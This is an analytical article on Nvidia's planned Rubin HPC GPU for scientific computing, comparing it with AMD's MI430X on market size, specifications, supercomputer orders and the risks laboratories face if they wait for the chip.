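Nvidia does not report how much it earns from HPC. Since early 2026, it has divided data-centre revenue into "Hyperscale", which covers public clouds and the largest internet companies, and "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise". National laboratories presumably belong in the second group, along with car makers and companies that rent out GPUs for AI. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing, the first group brought in $60.1 billion in the latest quarter and the second $47.5 billion. Data centres made up about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, as Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports.

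Market researchers offer some outside evidence. Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *Market Update*, estimate HPC spending for Hyperion Research. Seminara and Fernandez (2026) of the research company IDC cover servers of every kind, and Intersect360 Research's *AI Infrastructure Market Grew 60% in 2025* (2026) covers equipment for AI. The three count different things, so their figures overlap:

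| Market | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All servers | $444.1 billion | Seminara and Fernandez |
| AI infrastructure | more than $300 billion | Intersect360 Research |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, fiscal year to January 2026 | $193.7 billion | Nvidia |
| HPC and AI servers on customers' own sites | just under $30 billion | Joseph and colleagues |
| Of these, supercomputers costing $10–150 million | $9.5 billion | Joseph and colleagues |
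| Nvidia's HPC revenue | not published | |

If all the money spent on those HPC servers had gone to Nvidia, it would have made up about 15% of the company's data-centre revenue, which gives a rough upper limit on simulation's share. The true share must be much lower, because part of the money went to AMD, Intel and server makers. Hyperion's total also covers more than simulation. According to AIwire's *Hyperion Research Announces a 36.7% Increase in the HPC/AI Market Size* (2024), the firm widened its definition that year to include "AI-centric" servers, often from suppliers and buyers new to HPC. However, the limit leaves out simulations run in the cloud, where Hyperion says HPC spending grew by almost 30% in 2025.

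HPC is growing, but much more slowly than AI. ServerNews' *Рынок серверов для HPC и научных ИИ-задач вырос почти на 20 %* (2026) reports a Hyperion estimate of nearly 20% annual growth in the market for HPC and scientific AI servers. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 110% in the year to October. Hyperion expects sales of on-site HPC and AI servers to reach $54 billion by 2030, about an eighth of Nvidia's current annualised data-centre revenue.

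Individual orders are small as well. According to TechDefused, the three Los Alamos machines will have 4,034 Rubin GPUs in total. The Next Platform guessed that a Blackwell GPU in a GB200 superchip cost about $40,000 in 2025. At that price, the laboratory's GPUs would cost about $161 million, which Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in every three and a quarter hours. Rubins probably cost more, but even at twice the price, the order would equal about six and a half hours of revenue.

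### Can a separate chip pay for itself?

Nvidia doesn't publish what it costs to design a GPU, but industry estimates for a complex chip on a leading manufacturing process are several hundred million dollars. If Rubin HPC cost $1 billion to design, then at a price of $40,000 and Nvidia's overall gross margin of about 75%, each chip sold would contribute $30,000 towards the design cost. Nvidia would have to sell about 33,000 chips to break even, which is eight times the combined Los Alamos order.

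That many sales seem achievable over a few years, but some would add little to Nvidia's profit because the laboratories would have bought ordinary Rubins anyway. Each chip will also need HBM and advanced packaging, which Nvidia could otherwise use for AI GPUs. Nvidia can afford a billion dollars, since its operating expenses are $9.2 billion a quarter, but it may find engineers' time and manufacturing capacity harder to spare.

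Laboratories can't easily make up the difference by buying more hardware. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, points out that TOP500 performance no longer doubles every two years, and blames budgets more than technology. Hyperion also finds that HPC customers are buying fewer nodes because each one costs more.

A second chip also splits Nvidia's software work. CUDA programs should run on both kinds of Rubin, but Nvidia's engineers will have to tune their libraries for each chip's mix of cores and memory. They already do this for gaming, workstation and data-centre GPUs, so the extra work is probably modest.

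The supercomputer centres have a harder problem, because before buying they will have to estimate how much AI and how much simulation they will run. Suppose a centre buys 500 GPUs of each kind, but its researchers turn out to need 700 for simulation and 300 for AI. Either 200 AI GPUs sit idle, or researchers run simulations on chips that aren't ideal for them. If all 1,000 GPUs were the same type, the centre could switch 200 of them from AI to simulation. In Hyperion's 2026 survey, 94.8% of sites were using AI or soon would be, so most centres will face this choice.

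In June 2026 Nvidia itself was telling laboratories that they could use "a single platform" for conventional simulations and for training and running AI models, IT-Online reported. It announced the separate chip five months later.

### Why Nvidia might still want the laboratories

Competition is one reason. The Next Platform estimated in 2025 that Nvidia's price per teraflop of ordinary FP64 arithmetic had risen from $582 on the H100 to $875 on the B200. AMD's MI300X cost about $275 per teraflop, less than a third of the B200's price. These figures divide estimated prices by peak speeds, so they don't measure the cost of running a real simulation. But they do show the problem that a GPU designed for AI poses for laboratories, which would have paid 50% more for the same peak FP64 speed two years later. AMD's coming MI430X will give them another alternative to Nvidia.

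National laboratories also benefit Nvidia beyond the revenue from their orders. The Next Platform argues that HPC centres unintentionally laid the groundwork for the AI boom when they moved from CPUs to GPUs about 15 years ago. Their researchers wrote CUDA programs, found faults in the hardware and trained students who took those skills to other employers. If laboratories moved to AMD, some of that work would go into AMD's software instead. Nobody has reliably estimated the dollar value of these benefits, and they probably matter less now that AI companies employ so many CUDA programmers.

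### Three readings of the move

The Russian site ServerNews calls the announcement formally a return to traditional HPC, after years in which Nvidia concentrated on AI and relied on emulation for FP64. It says investors should care whether the new chip narrows the gap with AMD. Calling it a return makes sense for chip design, but Nvidia never stopped selling to scientists. In June it named three supercomputing centres in Germany and the United States that had chosen the ordinary Rubin.

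The French site Clubic puts more weight on the rivalry with AMD. Guyot (2026), in *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre*, writes that AMD is already ahead and that Rubin HPC will have to compete with its MI430X, due in 2027. The timing fits this explanation, because laboratories often choose a supplier years before a machine arrives, and an early announcement can persuade some of them to wait. SC26 was also a good place to reach them, with more than 23,000 attendees, over 40% more than the year before, according to Lockwood (2026), in *SC'26 recap*. But Nvidia left out FP64 speed, AMD's chief selling point, which a company that mainly wanted to answer AMD would normally talk about.

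According to TechSpot, Nvidia presents the chip as an extension of its AI business that will serve agents and commercial analytics. This explanation fits the known details best. Sorting matters far more to a database company than to most physicists, but neither sorting nor agents would explain why Nvidia needed to improve FP64. Analytics customers would also solve the problem of the small market, if they turn up. Still, Nvidia has a reason to connect any new product with AI, whatever its original purpose, because its investors are paying for AI.

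The three explanations can all be partly true. The most likely combination is that AMD influenced when Nvidia announced the chip, while the hope of customers beyond the laboratories made it worth designing. Several later details would help to settle the matter:

- **Native FP64 speed.** If it is half the FP32 speed, as on the H100, Nvidia designed the chip with traditional simulation in mind. A quarter or less would favour the AI and analytics explanation.
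- **Nvidia's AI GPUs in 2028.** If their FP64 speed falls back to the B300's level, one purpose of the split was to free up space on the AI chips.
- **Price.** An unusually low price per FP64 teraflop, especially in bids against AMD, would point to competition as the main motive.
- **The first large customers.** Orders from banks and cloud companies would support Nvidia's account. If nearly all the orders come from national laboratories, agents and analytics were mostly marketing.

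### How separate is it?

Rubin HPC will share a lot with Nvidia's AI products. It will run CUDA software, work with the same Vera CPU and go into a four-GPU node with the same layout as today's NVL4. The Rubin name is not much of a guide to the chip's design. Nvidia also used it for Rubin CPX, a planned GPU for AI models with very long inputs, but later dropped that chip.

The design could be anything from a repackaged Rubin to a largely new chip. If Kampman is right about four dies and Nvidia uses the existing Rubin die, the only new silicon might be in the package, and the design would cost far less than the $1 billion in the earlier example. But "sparse data acceleration" would then have to come from software or from hardware Rubin already has. A variant like the K80's, with a different mix of circuits in each SM, would cost more, though Nvidia could still reuse much of Rubin's design,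 including its memory controllers and its link to the CPU.

Nvidia hasn't disclosed the number of tensor cores, the figure that would best help buyers judge how different the chip is from Rubin. With two per SM instead of Rubin's four, a 50,000-core chip would have about 782, only 13% fewer than Rubin. A laboratory could then train surrogate models on the same GPUs that run its simulations, and would have less need to buy two kinds. With one per SM, the chip would have about 391, less than half of Rubin's total, and most centres would probably want some ordinary Rubins as well.

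## What can laboratories buy before 2028, and could the plan change?

A laboratory that needs a new machine before 2028 can buy Nvidia's current Rubin or, from 2027, AMD's Instinct MI430X, a GPU for much the same scientific work as Rubin HPC. Laboratories that wait for Rubin HPC risk changes to its release date and specifications. Nvidia has already cancelled one specialised Rubin chip.

### AMD's MI430X

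AMD lists the MI430X with up to 288 teraflops of native FP64 and 432 gigabytes of HBM4 memory with a bandwidth of up to 23.3 terabytes per second. The 288-teraflop figure is for vector operations, which stencils and sparse solvers use.

AMD already divides its range the way Nvidia now plans to, with the MI430X for simulation and the MI455X for AI. The MI455X has the same amount of memory as the MI430X but only about 5 teraflops of FP64. According to TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built*, AMD is shipping the MI455X first, in racks of 72 called Helios, and aims to ship the first MI430Xs in early 2027. The MI430X's 9.2 petaflops of FP4 are about a quarter of Rubin's speed and roughly equal to a B200's, which is still plenty for training surrogate models.

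*AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (Peddie, 2026) describes a node with one AMD CPU and four GPUs. Each GPU links directly to the other three, without a switch, and can send up to 384 gigabytes per second. A Rubin can send about four times as much over NVLink.

The slower link hardly matters for the metal block. With 1,000 cells a side and the four GPUs in a two-by-two square, each GPU needs about 63 microseconds to send a face to each of its two neighbours, if the link's bandwidth divides evenly between them. The memory traffic takes 687 microseconds, so the program can complete the exchange while that traffic is under way. The link matters more for sorting. If each GPU holds a billion 64-bit keys, the exchange takes about 16 milliseconds on AMD's node and 4 on Nvidia's. Including the sorting within each GPU, the job takes about 21 milliseconds on AMD's node and 11 on Nvidia's.

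All of AMD's figures for the MI430X are projections. In May, AMD (2026) expected "more than 200" teraflops of FP64, and by July its engineers had raised that to 288. AMD also projects that the MI430X will run four benchmarks 3.96 to 5.57 times as fast as its MI300A, the chip in El Capitan. Peddie notes that AMD measured the MI300A's performance but modelled the MI430X's.

Peddie also calculates that AMD expects to reach about 66% of the peak, or 190 teraflops, on Linpack, the TOP500 benchmark. On BabelStream, which tests memory speed by copying and adding long lists of numbers, AMD expects about 86%, or 20 terabytes per second. AMD's product page lists neither power nor price.

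### How it compares with today's Rubin

| | Rubin | MI430X | MI430X ÷ Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native FP64 (teraflops) | 33 | 288 | 8.7 |
| Memory (GB) | 288 | 432 | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 19.2 | 23.3 | 1.2 |
| FP4 (petaflops) | 35 | 9.2 | 0.26 |
| Link to other GPUs, each way (TB/s) | 1.5 | 0.384 | 0.26 |

AMD's lead in memory bandwidth is 21% against Nvidia's revised figure. AMD puts the lead at 6% because it used the 22 terabytes per second that Nvidia first promised.

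Under the roofline model, the benefit to a program depends on how many operations it does per byte:

| Program | Operations per byte | Limit on Rubin (teraflops) | Limit on MI430X (teraflops) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix × vector | 0.17 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Heat-flow step | 0.56 | 10.8 | 13.1 | 1.2 |
| A program in between | 5 | 33 | 116 | 3.5 |
| Dense matrix multiplication, native | more than 800 | 33 | 288 | 8.7 |

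The heat-flow step would use less than 5% of the MI430X's peak FP64 speed, so a laboratory that mostly runs similar programs has little reason to pay much extra for the unused capacity.

AMD's theoretical lead is largest for programs that multiply dense matrices, but those programs can also use emulation. Nvidia has measured 175 teraflops of emulated FP64 on Rubin, which reduces AMD's lead from 8.7 times to about 1.6 times. If AMD reaches only the 66% of peak that it projects for Linpack, the two chips would be nearly equal. AMD's advantage is most likely to hold for programs in the middle of the table, which are limited by Rubin's FP64 circuits but can't use emulation because they don't multiply large matrices.

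The MI430X's larger memory helps with problems that don't fit on one GPU. One MI430X could hold 27 billion cells of the metal block, a cube with 3,000 cells on each side, compared with 18 billion on one Rubin. A block of 54 billion cells would need two MI430Xs or three Rubins. The three Rubins would finish each step in 15 milliseconds instead of 18.5, because together they have more bandwidth. The better buy depends on the prices.

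### Why Rubin HPC isn't in the tables

Nvidia hasn't announced any of the Rubin HPC figures needed for either table. Estimates in earlier sections put its memory bandwidth between 21 and 33 terabytes per second, so it could be anywhere from 10% slower to 42% faster than the MI430X on memory-bound programs. They put its native FP64 performance between 58 and 113 teraflops, which would be between a fifth and two fifths of AMD's figure.

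HardverFokusz's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reports that the chip has places for eight HBM stacks, the same number as Rubin, though the Hungarian site may have counted them in Nvidia's picture. If the count is right, each stack would have to deliver 2.9 terabytes per second to match the MI430X, compared with 2.4 on Rubin.

AMD said in January 2026 that its next series, the MI500, would launch in 2027, but it hasn't said whether the series will include a chip for science.

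### Which supercomputers have already chosen?

Several large laboratories have committed to one company or the other:

| System | Site | GPU | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | MI430X | 2028 |
| Alice Recoque | France, for GENCI and CEA | MI430X | not given |
| Herder | HLRS, Stuttgart | MI430X | 2027 |
| Blue Lion | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, near Munich | Rubin | 2027 |
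| Doudna | NERSC, Berkeley | Rubin | 2026, as announced in 2025 |
| Mission | Los Alamos National Laboratory, US | Rubin | late 2027, as announced in 2025 |
| Vision | Los Alamos National Laboratory, US | Rubin | not given |

Los Alamos has also ordered Veritas, its machine for AI agents, without a public date.

AMD says Alice Recoque should exceed one exaflop (1,000 petaflops) on Linpack. Reaching that speed would take about 5,300 MI430X GPUs at 190 teraflops each. NVIDIA says Blue Lion will have about 30 times the computing power of the centre's current system.

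Doudna may be behind schedule. Nvidia expected manufacturers to start selling its four-GPU Rubin nodes only in the last quarter of 2026, and Doudna was not among the largest new systems on November's TOP500 list.

Oak Ridge's Discovery supercomputer is the most awkward case for Nvidia because it is due in the same year as Rubin HPC, and Oak Ridge, which used Nvidia's GPUs in Summit, chose AMD for it before Nvidia announced the chip.

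### Who has the larger share of the TOP500?

AMD leads Nvidia in CPUs on the November 2026 TOP500 list, but Nvidia leads by a wide margin in GPUs. AMD's CPUs are in 199 of the 500 systems (39.8%) and Intel's are in 50.4%, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives AMD a slightly higher share, perhaps because it also counts machines that combine AMD's GPUs with another company's CPUs.

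The June list is still a good guide to GPUs, because only 27 systems were new in November. ChainCatcher's *The latest supercomputer rankings have been released* repeats Nvidia's count of 238 systems with its GPUs, or 48%. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists 32 with AMD's Instinct GPUs, or 6%. Depending on which GPUs were in the new systems and the ones they replaced, Nvidia's share in November would be between 42% and 53%.

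In June, NVIDIA advertised a much higher share, 81%, by counting every system that used any of its technology, including the 376 with its networking.

AMD's system count on the TOP500 understates its position among the fastest machines. AMD powers four of the ten fastest, according to StorageReview's *AMD Powers 4 of the Top 10 on the June 2026 TOP500*, and the top ten didn't change in November. Two of AMD's four, El Capitan and Frontier, together provide about 16% of the list's total Linpack speed. Morgan considers Nvidia and AMD about even in HPC after excluding the many cloud and telecom systems, which he says do no real HPC work.

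Nvidia's lead in the number of systems still gives it an advantage with undecided buyers. Laboratories with years of CUDA code would have to convert and retest it to use AMD's GPUs, and some will prefer to wait for a better Nvidia chip.

### Which machines could use a chip that arrives in 2028?

Large supercomputers often enter service with GPUs that are already a few years old. The fastest new entry on the November list was HANGANG, a South Korean machine in 12th place. It uses Nvidia's GH200 superchips, which came out in 2023.

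A public laboratory usually starts by asking its researchers what they will need, then invites bids and signs a contract. While the manufacturer builds the machine, the laboratory may have to add power lines and cooling. Installation and acceptance tests then take months more. In December 2024, for example, the Leibniz centre chose HPE to build Blue Lion, more than two years before the machine was due to open to researchers.

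Most machines due in 2027 and many due in 2028 therefore already have a chip. If Nvidia ships Rubin HPC in mid-2028, the first large systems would probably open to researchers in late 2028 or 2029. Machines planned for around 2030, such as the successor to Fugaku that RIKEN is developing with Nvidia, are better candidates for Rubin HPC. El Capitan will be about six years old by then, a common age for replacing a large machine.

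Smaller orders can arrive sooner, especially for chips that already exist. AMD and the US Department of Energy announced Lux in October 2025, and it was 14th on the TOP500 about a year later. Lux uses the MI355X, which AMD had launched a few months before the deal. Lux and Discovery are part of the same $1 billion agreement.

Laboratories also compete with AI companies for hardware. The November TOP500 list had 27 new systems, the fewest ever "by a wide margin" (TOP500, 2026). *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the slump to AI data centres buying up new hardware. Laboratories could face the same competition for Rubin HPC.

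### Is it worth waiting?

Suppose a laboratory has money for one machine, which it will run until the end of 2031. If it installs Rubins in January 2027, it gets five years of work. If it waits until July 2028 for Rubin HPC, it gets three and a half years, so the new machine has to do at least 1.43 times as much work per year to match the Rubins' total. If the chip arrives in January 2029, it has to do 1.67 times as much.

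A memory-bound program would run about 1.7 times as fast on Rubin HPC if Nvidia kept Rubin's ratio of bandwidth to cores. If the laboratory could also buy the same number of GPUs, it would get 19% more work done by the end of 2031 by waiting until July 2028, but only 2% more by waiting until January 2029. If Rubin HPC had 24 terabytes per second, the program would run only 1.25 times as fast, and the laboratory would get less done by waiting until either date. A higher price would also weaken the case for waiting, and researchers would have to keep using the old machine until the new one arrived.

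### How well does Nvidia keep to its plans?

Nvidia has delivered its main data-centre GPUs fairly close to schedule. Its more unusual designs have a worse record:

| Product | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Third quarter of 2022 | First systems shipped in October 2022 |
| B200 | Late 2024 | Nvidia had to fix a design flaw, and large deliveries began in early 2025 |
| B300 | Second half of 2025 | Shipped on time |
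| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | Shipments due in autumn 2026, with memory bandwidth 13% lower than first promised |
| Rubin CPX | End of 2026 | Cancelled |
| Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | Reports of a smaller design and a rack delay to 2028, though Nvidia says its roadmap is intact |

Nvidia's statements about production do not help much to predict deliveries. *Nvidia introduces Vera Rubin, a seven-chip AI platform* (2026) reported in March that the chips were "now in full production". In June, *NVIDIA ramps Vera Rubin CPU platform into full production* (2026) reported that the platform had entered full production and that shipments would begin in the autumn.

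Rubin CPX, which Nvidia announced in September 2025, is the closest precedent for Rubin HPC because it was also a specialised addition to the Rubin family. A language model first processes the whole input, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer piece by piece, which depends mostly on memory speed. Nvidia designed the CPX for the first stage. It had 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, a cheaper kind of memory than HBM, and was meant to work alongside ordinary Rubin GPUs.

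Three months later, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, whose chips are very fast at the second stage. By March 2026 the list of chips in the Vera Rubin platform included a Groq processor but no CPX. According to HardverFokusz, Nvidia confirmed that it had cancelled the CPX when it announced Rubin HPC. ServerNews cites the cancellation as a reason to treat the 2028 date with caution.

Nvidia seems to have dropped the CPX because it found a better way to serve the same AI customers. That is less likely to happen to Rubin HPC, since no other Nvidia chip is aimed mainly at simulation. But the simulation market is much smaller, so if Nvidia ran short of engineers or packaging capacity, it could postpone Rubin HPC more easily than an AI GPU.

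Nvidia's leadership is another uncertainty. HardverFokusz reported in mid-November that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive, and TechSpot reported on a petition for his return. Nothing indicates that the reported resignation affects Rubin HPC, but new chief executives often review products that are still years from sale.

A cancelled chip can set a laboratory back by years. Argonne planned to install its Aurora supercomputer in 2018 with Intel's Knights Hill processor, which Intel cancelled in 2017. Argonne and Intel redesigned the machine around a different chip and didn't finish installing it until 2023.

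### What to ask Nvidia before waiting

Large laboratories can often get confidential specifications long before the public does, so some may already have answers to a few of these questions:

- In which quarter of 2028 will our order arrive? A date for the "first customers" is of little use to a laboratory that isn't one of them.
- If the chip is late or Nvidia cancels it, what do we get instead? A contract could promise ordinary Rubins or their successors at a fixed price, and temporary use of other GPUs during the delay.
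- How fast will our own programs run? A laboratory should ask for guaranteed times on a few of its most important simulations, with a price cut if the machine misses them.
- Will the memory deliver at least 23.3 terabytes per second? If not, the MI430X may be faster on memory-bound programs and available a year earlier.
- How much of the FP64 speed is native, and how many tensor cores are left for emulation and surrogate models?
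- Can we put Rubin HPC boards into the NVL4 racks on sale now? If the power and cooling are compatible, a laboratory could buy some Rubins in 2027 and add the new chips later.
- How many chips has Nvidia set aside for laboratories, and can an AI customer outbid us for them?
- What will each GPU cost, and how much power will it draw? In the example above, a Rubin HPC that arrived in July 2028 and ran 1.7 times as fast as Rubin could cost at most 19% more per GPU before waiting stopped paying off.
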